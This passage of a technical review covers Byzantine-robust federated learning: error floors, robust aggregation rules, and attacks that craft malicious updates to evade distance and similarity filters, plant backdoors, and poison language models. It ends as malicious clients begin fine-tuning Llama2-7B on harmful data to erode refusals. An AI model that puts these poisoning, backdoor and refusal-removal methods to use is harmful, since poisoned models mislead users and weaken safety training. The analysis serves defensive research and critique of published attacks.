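Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, x. Eight are hospitals, each with the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The other two are law firms, each with the loss (x − 5)²/2, which is lowest at x = 5. If all ten are honest, the average loss is lowest at x = 1. If the law firms are instead attackers behaving as if they had such data, the right answer is x = 0, the best value for the hospitals. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. The answer with the smallest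 worst-case error is x = 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

To generalise this, Karimireddy and colleagues measure heterogeneity by the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and assume that it never exceeds a limit ζ²:

average over honest i of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ², for every x

If a share δ of clients is malicious, then for any algorithm there are honest loss functions for which the squared gradient at its result is at least of order δζ², compared with zero for a perfect result. The excess loss is at least of order δζ²/μ, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. Running more rounds doesn't remove this error, and neither would showing the server each client's entire loss function, since the attackers imitate a whole function. Only outside information, such as a trusted dataset or knowledge of who the clients are, could distinguish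 attackers from honest clients.

This limits what any defence can guarantee, but it doesn't mean that attackers can do what they like. The attackers in the proof influence the model exactly as much as two honest law firms would, so the harm is what the federation would have accepted from real members. The floor falls in proportion to δ, so at a given ζ² it is twenty times lower with 1% malicious clients than with 20%. The loss functions are a worst case, chosen to make the two situations match. Only experiments can show whether the firm that tests networks for weaknesses really sends the same updates as an attacker who wants to remove refusals.

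The theorem largely does not cover backdoors. Karimireddy and colleagues study overall accuracy and leave targeted attacks aside. A backdoor affects inputs that honest clients may never have, so it can add almost nothing to their average loss. A federation could therefore train a model that comes very close to the theorem's lower bound and still contains a backdoor.

### A lower breaking point

A single limit ζ² for all possible models is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a tiny counterexample from least-squares regression, with two clients holding one data point each. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so the average squared distance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They let the permitted difference grow with the honest average gradient instead:

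average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the optimum, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. Under this assumption, an algorithm can guarantee something only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even then its excess loss is, in the worst case, at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The breaking point is the usual 1/2 when B² = 0, and it falls to 1/3 at B² = 1, 1/4 at B² = 2 and 1/10 at B² = 8. If two of ten clients are malicious, the factor multiplying G²/8μ rises from 1/3 at B² = 0 to 1 at B² = 2. There is no guarantee once B² reaches 3.

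The proof shows how a minority can determine the outcome. It divides the clients into three groups: f clients who strongly prefer a model z, another f who strongly prefer the model 0, and the rest, who weakly prefer 0. Either of the strong groups could be the malicious one. If the first group is honest, the best model is close to z, because the majority's preference for 0 is so weak, but if that group is malicious, the best model is 0. The weaker the majority's preference, the farther apart these two models can be. Something similar seems plausible for refusals, since most clients' text might hardly touch on dangerous requests, which would leave the outcome to the few clients whose text does.

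Allouah and colleagues also saw defences fail early in practice. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added between one and nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, a remedy described below.

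More sophisticated training algorithms don't get below the error floor. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that plain gradient descent with a good enough robust aggregation rule reaches the floor, up to a constant factor, when the malicious share is small enough. Their faster algorithms reach the same error in fewer rounds.

### When extra parameters help

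The floor has one exception, which favours large models. If G is zero, every honest client's gradient vanishes at the same point, so a single model suits all of them perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum despite the attackers, because as the honest clients' updates converge, any client still pushing the model elsewhere stands out. They argue that G is zero when a model has enough parameters to fit every client's data, and that most realistic models do.

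This probably does not cover federated fine-tuning. The theorem requires B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant describing the aggregation rule. Even if c were 1, B² would have to be below 1/12 with a fifth of clients malicious (δ = 0.2). When G is zero, honest gradients would then typically have to differ from their average by less than 29% of its length throughout training. Adding parameters also doesn't remove every disagreement between clients. If one client's data contains an answer to a question and another's contains a refusal of the identically worded question, no model can fit both.

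### Bucketing and mixing

The floor applies to the best possible rule, and the standard rules do much worse. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the standard rules can fail even with no attacker present. Suppose about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1. Krum and both medians are designed to find a typical client's value, but no client is typical here, so they output either +1 or −1 even though the average is near 0.

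An attacker can make this worse with what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client. No filter can tell the copies from the original, because the copied update is honest. The copies give that client's data too much weight in the model.

Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages are more alike than the original updates, with a variance s times smaller. But one malicious client can corrupt the average of its whole bucket, so the malicious share of the averages can be up to s times larger than that of the original updates. The table shows their results on handwritten digits with buckets of two. The first pair of columns covers very uneven data with no attackers, and the second covers 25 clients,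 five of which carry out a mimic attack.

| Rule | No attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Bucketing helps every rule except the plain average. The plain average is still the best of the four in this test, but it has no protection against cruder attacks.

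Small federations can't easily tolerate the way bucketing spreads malicious updates across averages. If ten clients, three of them malicious, are randomly grouped into buckets of two, the server gets five averages. Two times out of three, the attackers land in three different buckets and corrupt three of the five averages.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object to this reliance on luck and propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which works without shuffling. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. They tested it on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). Averaging with no attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. The figures below show accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks in each case.

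| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing clearly works better here, though it still loses about 20 points or more compared with training without attackers.

The theory behind mixing uses a robustness coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, whatever the attackers send, the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest updates from that average. When f of n clients are malicious, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for two malicious clients out of ten. The standard rules have much weaker guarantees. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that Multi-Krum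 is robust in this sense. For the same ten clients, their upper bounds on κ are about 4.4 for Multi-Krum, when it averages eight updates, and 7.8 for Krum.

Mixing changes κ to at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). This is a large improvement when attackers are rare, but with two attackers among ten clients the bound is 2(κ + 1), which is worse than κ. The guarantee improves only if fewer than about one client in nine is malicious. Mixing still helped in the digit experiment, where almost one client in four was malicious, but the formula doesn't account for those gains.

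Mixing also doesn't preserve the contribution of an honest client with unusual data. Suppose the clients are nine hospitals and one law firm, with f set to 2. Each hospital's mixed update averages the eight nearest updates and drops the two farthest, including the law firm's. Seven-eighths of the law firm's own mixed update comes from hospitals. If the server then averaged all ten mixed updates, the law firm's weight would be 1/80 instead of 1/10, so mixing would protect the model largely by ignoring the client that differs.

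### Robust averages and the number of clients

The coefficient κ multiplies the total spread of the honest updates, which grows with d even though κ itself doesn't contain d. With unit noise in 16.8 million parameters, even the best possible κ of 1/3 allows an error of length √(d/3), or about 2,400. Gaucher and colleagues note that the usual definition hides this dependence, and that some methods have an error that doesn't depend on dimension. These methods come from high-dimensional robust mean estimation, a branch of statistics that Ilias Diakonikolas and others developed.

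To move an average far in some direction, attackers must place their points far out in that direction, which increases the spread along it. DnC applies this idea in a simplified form by dropping the updates farthest out along the direction of largest spread. The full methods remove or down-weight points only if the spread is more than honest data would produce, then check the spread again. The remaining error depends on the honest spread in the worst single direction rather than the total over all directions. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the variance is σ² in the worst direction and dσ² in total, so the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of √d. In the example, the bound would fall from 2,400 to less than 1.

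According to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), such estimators converge at a nearly optimal rate in federated learning as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. But the gain of √d requires enough updates to reveal the spread in every direction, and eight honest updates in 16.8 million dimensions are too few. Their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the updates show equally large spread in seven directions and none in the remaining millions. The largest spread in any direction is then a seventh of the total, and the bound shrinks by √7, or 2.6, instead of 4,096. A lone attacker with a harmful change of length 4,096 would look like one more honest client with its own noise. The server would need about as many clients as parameters to get the full benefit.

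Malicious updates are easier to detect if honest updates differ along only a few directions, because a hundred clients might be enough to learn twenty such directions. A defence could then easily spot an attacker's change outside them, but the differences between honest clients would still hide a change along them, such as one in the direction that separates hospitals from law firms.

Theorists disagree about how much dimension matters. Bareilles and colleagues say malicious updates are hard to identify partly because neural networks have extremely high dimension. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) lists very high dimension, along with heterogeneity, as a limitation of the whole theory. However, some of the dependence on dimension has turned out to come from the proofs. Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for the coordinate-wise median included a factor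 of d, the dimension, which they suspected came from their choice of measure. *Fixing by Mixing* removed this factor for both the median and the trimmed mean.

For rules that use only distances, the model's size hardly matters once the updates are given. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, start from the fact that M updates span at most M dimensions, however long they are. The server can multiply each update by a random matrix that shortens it to k numbers, run Krum or the geometric median on the short versions, and apply the resulting weights to the full updates. With probability at least 1 − p, all squared distances stay within a fraction ε of their true values if

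k ≥ (18/ε²) · (M + 2 ln(2/p))

For ten clients, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, k is about 37,000, whether the update has 16.8 million numbers or 6.7 billion. The part of the final error due to attackers grows by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or 1.22. The method doesn't work for the median or the trimmed mean, because the random matrix mixes all the parameters.

Zuo and colleagues wanted to save computing time, and they report speed-ups of orders of magnitude on image datasets with competitive accuracy. Their result also means that Krum's worst-case guarantee is nearly as good with 37,000 numbers as with billions. The short versions lose fine detail, however. The shift of length 500 changed the squared distance by 0.75%, far less than the 10% error allowed here, so a server would have to measure the full updates to catch such a small change.

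## Experiments with updates crafted to look benign

Theory shows that an attacker can hide near the average of the honest updates, but it doesn't quantify the harm the attacker can do from there. Researchers have measured that harm with crafted updates since 2019, mostly on small image classifiers. The studies on language models date from 2025 and 2026 and reuse many of the same ideas.

### Staying within one standard deviation

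In *A Little Is Enough*, Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg devised an attack that later authors call ALIE. The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter. To stop the model from learning, every malicious client then sends μ + zσ for each parameter, with the same z throughout.

The attacker wants the largest z at which its value can still pass as the median. Since it controls only a minority of clients, it needs some honest clients to lie even farther out. With n clients, m of them malicious, it needs

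s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

of them, so it picks the z that a share s/n of a normal distribution exceeds. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, s is 2 and z is 1.75. With two attackers among seven, as in the later language-model experiments, s is again 2, but that is now a much larger share of the clients, and z falls to 0.57.

When z is below one, the ALIE update lies nearer the mean than honest updates do. With d parameters, honest updates lie about σ√d from the mean, while the ALIE update, which has no noise of its own, lies only zσ√d away. It is also closer to each honest update than honest updates are to one another. The table gives these distances in units of σ√d, assuming independent noise.

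| Update | Distance from the mean | Distance from an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| ALIE, z = 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| ALIE, z = 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| ALIE, z = 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

Krum favours such updates. With seven clients and f = 2, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. An ALIE update has an identical copy at distance zero and two honest neighbours at distance 1.15σ√d, so its score is 2.6dσ². An honest update scores 4.6dσ². Krum would therefore select the malicious update, although two attackers among seven are within its guaranteed limit. Because of the identical copy, it would do so until z reaches about 1.4.

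Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which they split at random among 51 workers. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The second column below gives the share of that accuracy the model lost when about 20% of workers were malicious and z was 1. The third gives the success rate of a backdoor version of the attack, with 12 malicious workers and z set to 0.2.

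| Rule | Accuracy lost | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best on both measures because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients move by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36. Krum adopts one client's update whole, so it passes on the full shift whenever it picks a malicious one. But plain averaging is defenceless against crude updates and is also vulnerable to subtle backdoors. On handwritten digits, a backdoor with z = 1 succeeded every time under plain averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 95.6%.

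To plant the backdoor, the attacker starts from the estimated mean and trains on images that carry the trigger. The training loss penalises distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The attacker then clips every parameter to within zσ of the mean, so no single value looks unusual, but the values together can still encode the backdoor.

The experiments used larger shifts than the formula recommends. For 12 attackers among 51 workers it gives z = 0.60, but the shift was 1.5 on digits and 1 on photographs. (Bulyan is a special case. If all 12 attackers survive its first stage, they make up 12 of the 27 remaining updates, and the formula then gives 1.45.)

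The same shift also reduced accuracy far more on the harder task. When every worker added half a standard deviation, accuracy on photographs fell from 59.6% to 28.4%, while accuracy on digits fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%. Baruch and colleagues explain that workers' updates vary more on a harder task, which lets the attacker make larger changes. But the photograph network has about a million parameters and the digit network about 80,000, so this comparison can't separate the effect of that variation from the effect of network size.

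### Pushing against the direction of training

Fang and colleagues chose the direction of the attack more deliberately. Let s be a list of signs, +1 for each parameter that would increase this round without an attack and −1 for each that would decrease. If w is the global model without the attack and w′ the model with it, the attacker tries to maximise

sᵀ(w − w′)

This pushes every parameter against the direction of honest training. The constraint depends on the aggregation rule, which the attacker either knows or guesses.

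Against Krum, one malicious client sends the previous global model minus λs, and the other malicious clients send near copies of it so that it has close neighbours. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum would select the result. Fang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on λ, which depends on how far honest models lie from each other and from the previous global model, with both distances divided by √d, where d is the number of parameters. The attacker can therefore change each parameter more when honest models differ more, but not merely because the model has more parameters.

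The malicious clients attack the trimmed mean and the median by sending, for each parameter, a value just above the largest honest value or just below the smallest, whichever pushes the model against the direction of training. Trimming limits the resulting shift but doesn't remove it.

The table gives the error rates of a digit classifier when 20 of 100 clients were malicious. In the "partial" column the attacker knew only its own 20 clients' data and models, and in the "full" column it knew all 100 clients'.

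| Rule | No attack | Random values | Flipped labels | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Random updates had no effect, and training on flipped labels had little effect, so the careful placement of the update mattered. Krum again did much worse than rules that treat each parameter separately.

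Fang and colleagues also tested two defences that do not compare models by distance or similarity. One rejects local models that raise the global model's error rate on a validation dataset held by the server, and the other rejects those that raise its loss. The loss test stopped attacks designed against the trimmed mean but not those designed against Krum.

### The farthest honest pair as the limit

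Min-Max and Min-Sum, the attacks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, introduced in 2021, don't require the attacker to know the aggregation rule. The malicious update is the honest average plus a harmful vector p, scaled by a factor γ:

Δ_mal = average of honest Δᵢ + γp

The attacker makes γ as large as a plausibility limit allows. For Min-Max, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

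maxᵢ ‖Δ_mal − Δᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖

Min-Sum instead adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones. This total may not exceed the largest such total among the honest updates.

If honest updates differ only by independent noise, both limits allow a shift of about σ√d, or one standard deviation per parameter, much like ALIE. The limits are looser when members hold different kinds of data. In a federation of nine hospitals and one law firm, for example, the law firm's distance from the hospitals sets the Min-Max limit, so one unusual but honest member allows the attacker a larger shift.

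In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the Min-Max attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 10 malicious clients out of 50. Under Multi-Krum, the error rate rose from about 11% to 43% with evenly distributed data and to 62% with uneven data. The attack was also stronger with uneven data under the other six rules tested. But it barely affected FLTrust, where error stayed below 13%, and on CIFAR-10 it did not harm Multi-Krum.

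Attacks of this kind have two weaknesses. First, *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) points out that the attacker optimises only the size of the shift, along a direction fixed in advance. Its attack predicts an honest model from past global models, then retrains that model to be inaccurate while changing it as little as possible. Second, the harm can cancel out if the direction changes from round to round. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) therefore coordinates malicious updates across rounds instead of only within one. Neither attack needs to see honest clients' updates.

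### Newer attacks on image classifiers

Guo and colleagues concentrate existing attacks in a tiny part of the network, which they call a pill. It usually contains one neuron per layer, with more in the last two layers. The attacker picks a random starting neuron in the first layer, then follows the largest connection weights to choose a neuron in each later layer. The attacker runs an existing attack on the pill alone and fills in the rest of the update with the average of the honest updates from the clients it controls. Over several rounds, it also shrinks the connections between the pill and the rest of the network towards zero, so that honest training interferes less with the poison. Finally, it rescales the update to pass distance and cosine checks.

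The table shows error rates for Min-Max on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data and 20% of 30 clients malicious.

| Rule | No attack | Min-Max | Min-Max in a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 48% | 50% | 71% |
| FLAME | 49% | 52% | 81% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 55% | 57% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 46% | 64% |
| DnC | 44% | 51% | 54% |

An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing among ten classes. DnC is the exception, since the pill added only three points to the error. Perhaps malicious updates that all alter a few important parameters create the one-directional spread that DnC looks for. On Fashion-MNIST, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 20% nearly doubled the average error the pill added, from 14 points to 27.

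The method may not carry over to federated fine-tuning, because it rewrites individual neurons and cuts their connections, and a client limited to low-rank changes may be unable to do this.

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks federations in which the server doesn't wait for slow clients but combines, at regular intervals, whatever updates have arrived. Some updates therefore start from an old global model, and the server has to tolerate differences between honest updates that come from their age as well as their data.

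The attacker uses that tolerance as its limit. It never sees an honest client's model, so it uses one of its own local models from several rounds earlier to estimate how outdated an honest one could be. It first trains a model to give wrong answers, then trains each malicious model partly to imitate the first and partly to predict the correct labels, until the loss is within 2.5 times that of the outdated model. Finally, it scales the result so that its distance from the global model is at most 0.8 times the outdated model's distance.

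With 20% of 60 clients malicious and evenly distributed clothing images, the new attack cut accuracy by 59 points under the median, 36 under the trimmed mean and 13 under norm clipping. ALIE cut it by less than five points under each. But the comparison favours the new attack, because its malicious clients report every round, while those running the older attacks report at their normal speeds. Given the range of speeds in the experiment, about 20 honest updates would arrive per round alongside 12 malicious ones, so malicious clients would send about 38% of updates rather than 20%. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that infrequent participation weakens the older attacks.

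They also say that attacks generally do more damage when data is less evenly distributed. Their own attack followed this pattern under seven of eight defences on clothing images but only four of eight on traffic signs, so uneven data didn't consistently help the attacker.

### GRMP: imitating the relations between updates

ALIE and Min-Max use simple statistics of honest updates, such as averages and distances. Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker can imitate honest updates more closely by learning how they relate to one another. Kai Li, a co-author, had already worked on such attacks against ordinary federated learning. In that earlier work, the attacker intercepts honest updates and models them with a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and then rebuilds it. The attacker then uses the rebuilt graph to produce a malicious update, which it adjusts to reduce the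 model's accuracy.

Graph representation-based model poisoning (GRMP) is the 2025 version for language models. It treats each honest update as a node and links two nodes if their cosine similarity is high enough. The attacker looks for an update that does as much damage as possible while still fitting the pattern of links.

Cai and colleagues tested GRMP over 20 rounds with six clients, two of them malicious. The model was DistilBERT, a compressed language model with about 67 million parameters that is suited to classifying text rather than writing it. It sorted articles from the standard AG News dataset into four topics. The attackers wanted it to label business stories containing words such as "stock" or "earnings" as sports. The server's only defence was a cosine filter whose threshold changed from round to round.

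Both attackers passed the filter in every round. Their success rate was below 2% at first but later reached 60%, while overall accuracy stayed around 83%. The abstract describes a substantial loss of accuracy, but the results section presents the 83% as evidence that the attack preserved performance. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the same federation without an attack, which would show which description is right. It also doesn't test a simpler attack, such as having a third of the clients train on mislabelled business stories. That might have worked as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the graph was necessary.

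A follow-up later that year, *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), changed the attack's goal to lowering overall accuracy. The experiments used seven clients, two of them malicious, and ran for 50 rounds. The only limit on the malicious update was that its distance from the global update could not exceed the average for honest clients. GRMP lowered DistilBERT's average accuracy on AG News from about 92.0% to 81.7%, compared with 89.5% under ALIE. With Pythia, a text-generating model of 160 million parameters, ALIE lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 86.8%, while GRMP made it swing between 25% and 70%. An operator who tested this model on a few hundred labelled articles would have noticed the loss of accuracy, whatever the updates looked like.

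### AugMP: matching distance and similarity

The 2026 attack, AugMP, is the most developed of the series. Cai and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem:

maximise F(w′), subject to dist(Δ_mal, Δ_global) ≤ d_T and cos(Δ_mal, Δᵢ) ≤ δ_T

F(w′) is the loss of the global model after the attack, Δ_global is the combined update, and d_T and δ_T are the server's thresholds, which the attacker knows. The attack works as follows:

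1. The attacker observes honest clients' updates in the current round and selects 500 or 1,000 parameters.
2. It builds a graph in which each node is a parameter. Two parameters have a strong link if their values are similar across the observed clients.
3. A graph autoencoder learns the pattern of links and produces a rebuilt version of it.
4. The attacker breaks the honest values down into components based on the original graph, then recombines them using the rebuilt graph. The result is a new set of values that resembles an honest update.
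5. It adjusts these values to raise the loss, with penalties that keep distance and similarity near their thresholds.

For the last step, the attacker maximises

F(w′) − λ(dist − d_T) − θ(cos − δ_T) − (ρ₁/2)(dist − d_T)² − (ρ₂/2)(cos − δ_T)²

where λ and θ are weights that it adjusts along the way, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are fixed penalties. The similarity limit is unusual because it is only an upper limit. On its own, it would permit an update that pointed in the opposite direction to everyone else's. The squared terms prevent this by penalising values below the threshold as well as above it. They also stop the update from moving too close to the average, as ALIE's does.

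The graph is built from little data, because the federation has five honest clients and each parameter therefore has at most five values per round. Two unrelated parameters with five random values each would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.45, positive or negative, by chance. Many of the correlations that the autoencoder learns may therefore be accidental.

Cai and colleagues again used two malicious clients, 50 rounds and uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.3). They tested three models on AG News and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten categories. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. For Yahoo! Answers, the falls they report in their text don't match those calculated from their accuracy table.

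| Model | Parameters | AG News | Yahoo!, from the text | Yahoo!, from the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 10 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 26 | 13 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 5.8 | 11 | 14.4 |

The differences are small for DistilBERT and Pythia but larger for Qwen2.5. They don't change the conclusion that AugMP hurts all three models under plain averaging.

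The poisoned Qwen2.5 model could also generate fluent reasons for its mistakes. When it labelled the sale of an insurer's investment unit to BlackRock as "Sci/Tech", the reason it generated was that BlackRock was a technology company.

To find out which parts of AugMP mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time on AG News. Without the penalty terms, the malicious updates' distances from the global update ranged from 1.0 to 2.8, while honest ones mostly stayed between 1.7 and 2.3. When they removed the graph, they built the malicious update from the average of the honest ones. Its distance was about 60% below the honest values, and its similarity was about 80% above them.

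The graph's effect on damage is harder to interpret. Removing it reportedly reduced the damage by about 12% on DistilBERT and 20% on Pythia. If these are percentage points, the DistilBERT figure is larger than the entire 10-point fall. If they are shares of the damage, the graph accounts for only a small part of it and mainly helps disguise the updates.

### Too close and too similar

In the AugMP experiments, ALIE's updates were easy to spot because they were much closer to the global update than honest updates were, and more similar to other clients' updates. The geometry above predicts this for a small z. Cai and colleagues conclude that ALIE is easier to detect than AugMP.

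Krum would probably select the ALIE update, and a filter that removes distant updates would keep it. The cosine filter in the first GRMP experiment removed clients whose similarity was too low, so it would have kept the ALIE update too. To flag the update, a server would also have to treat unusual closeness as suspicious, as FoolsGold does and as FedGraph later did for language models.

An attacker who expected such a check could add random noise to the ALIE update. With z = 0.57, noise of 0.82 standard deviations per parameter would put the update as far from the mean as an honest one. If the two attackers added independent noise, their updates would also be less alike, and the noise would partly cancel in the average. Cai and colleagues compared AugMP only with ordinary ALIE and with random updates, so they don't show that an attacker needs a graph to match the distances of honest updates.

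The comparison of damage also puts ALIE at a disadvantage, because Cai and colleagues combined the clients' updates with a plain average. ALIE was designed to defeat robust aggregation rules, and "A Little Is Enough", the paper that introduced it, found that it was weakest against the plain average. With two of seven clients malicious and z = 0.57, ALIE moves that average by only 0.16 standard deviations per parameter.

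### Whether AugMP defeats a defence

Cai and colleagues say that AugMP evades distance- and similarity-based defences, but they didn't test it against any. All their accuracy figures come from runs that used plain averaging. Their evidence is a set of plots in which the distances and similarities of malicious updates overlap with those of honest ones. The 2025 follow-up has the same gap. In the series, the only defence that filtered updates was the cosine filter in the first GRMP experiment.

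The plots are relevant but not sufficient, because they show each update's distance from the global update, which already includes the attackers' contributions. Suppose that both attackers send the same update and all seven clients have equal weight. The global update then lies two-sevenths of the way from the honest average to the attackers' update, so the attackers appear closer to it than they are to the honest average. If the harmful change is at right angles to the differences among honest clients, the attackers could be about 1.5 times as far from the honest average as honest clients are and still appear at the same distance in the plots.

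Krum compares updates with their nearest neighbours rather than with the global update. It might still choose a malicious update in this situation, because each attacker's update would have an identical neighbour. If the attackers' updates differed from one another, as AugMP's similarity limit encourages, Krum might well reject them, but the plots don't show which would happen.

The median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping limit the effect of extreme values or long updates, whether or not the sender looks suspicious. An update that is indistinguishable from benign ones could therefore still do much less harm under these rules than under plain averaging, but only an experiment can show how much less. The results on image classifiers make it plausible that AugMP would get past Krum, but they vary widely between rules and datasets.

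### Model size and update length

The largest model in any of the three studies has about 500 million parameters. With rank-8 LoRA, AugMP's clients train between 0.89 and 1.09 million parameters, fewer than the 1.66 million in one of the 2016 digit-recognition networks. Yet the studies often cite the size of language models as a reason attacks are hard to detect. The first GRMP paper refers to billion-parameter models, whose "immense parameter space" supposedly gives attackers more flexibility.

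On AG News, the largest of the three models lost the least accuracy. The random attack and ALIE also did less damage to Qwen2.5 than to DistilBERT. The results therefore don't show that larger models are more vulnerable, but they can't establish the opposite trend either, because the models differ in design and training as well as size.

A better test keeps the model fixed and varies the number of trainable parameters. Cai and colleagues ran this test on Yahoo! Answers and got the following accuracies.

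| Model | No attack, rank 8 | Attack, rank 8 | Attack, rank 32 | Attack, rank 128 | Attack, largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.9% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 61.2% | 52.6% (all parameters) |
| Pythia | 64.0% | 49.1% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 52.4% (all parameters) |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.2% (rank 256) |

As the number of trainable parameters grew, accuracy fell for DistilBERT, rose for Qwen2.5, and fell and then rose for Pythia. Qwen2.5 gained six percentage points as its update grew from 1.1 million to 34.6 million numbers, so a longer update does not reliably make attacks more harmful. (The text reports Qwen2.5's accuracy only up to 59.4% and omits the final 60.2%.)

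Even this test is flawed, because the accuracy without an attack is available only at rank 8, and that accuracy can also change with the number of trainable parameters. If the unattacked Qwen2.5 model also improved by six points at rank 256, the attack would be just as damaging as at rank 8. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general rule in either direction. It also measures harm, while the claim about parameter count is mainly about detectability.

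### What the attacker has to see

AugMP requires the attacker to see honest clients' individual updates from the same round before the malicious clients send their own. The 2025 follow-up justifies this by noting that anyone nearby can pick up a wireless transmission. However, an eavesdropper couldn't read the updates if clients encrypted them in transit, as most internet services do. An attacker without this access would have to estimate what honest updates look like.

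The image experiments show that an attacker can succeed by estimating the honest updates instead of seeing them. Baruch and colleagues designed ALIE for an attacker who knows only its own workers' data, although they assumed that all workers draw from the same distribution. In Fang and colleagues' digit experiment, letting the attacker see every client's model raised the error rate under Krum only from 75% to 77%. But for a simpler digit classifier under the trimmed mean, it raised the error rate from 23% to 52%. The benefit of seeing honest updates therefore depends on the aggregation rule and the model.

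An attacker has more difficulty estimating the average honest update in a small federation. Suppose it trains honestly on each of its clients' clean data and averages the results. If the noise is independent, an attacker with 20 of 100 clients would have an error of about 0.25σ√d, which leaves plenty of room for a harmful change. With two of seven clients, the error would be about 0.84σ√d, so the estimate would be almost as far from the honest average as a typical honest update, even before the attacker added anything harmful. Uneven data could make the error larger.

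The attacker could improve this estimate by working out its peers' average update from past global models. But the current round's average may differ, and neither average shows how individual clients' updates vary, which AugMP's graph depends on. Cai and colleagues don't test a version of AugMP that has to estimate this variation, so their results apply to an attacker who can read other clients' messages.

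## Experiments in which clients train a language model on harmful data

AugMP's attacker must read other clients' updates and compute an imitation of them. An attacker who trains on harmful text can skip both steps, because its client runs the same training code as the others and differs only in its data.

### An attack on refusals

Ye and colleagues tested this kind of attack on Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client held 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server selected three clients, and each trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for ten steps on batches of 16. Training started from the pretrained model, not the chat version that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The model therefore had to learn to refuse such requests mostly from the honest clients' data, while training on the attackers' data pushed it to comply.

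The honest clients held conversations between people and chatbots, taken from one of two public collections, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The malicious clients held harmful questions with harmful answers. These came either from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people marked answers as safe or unsafe, or from another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which generated them without manual work.

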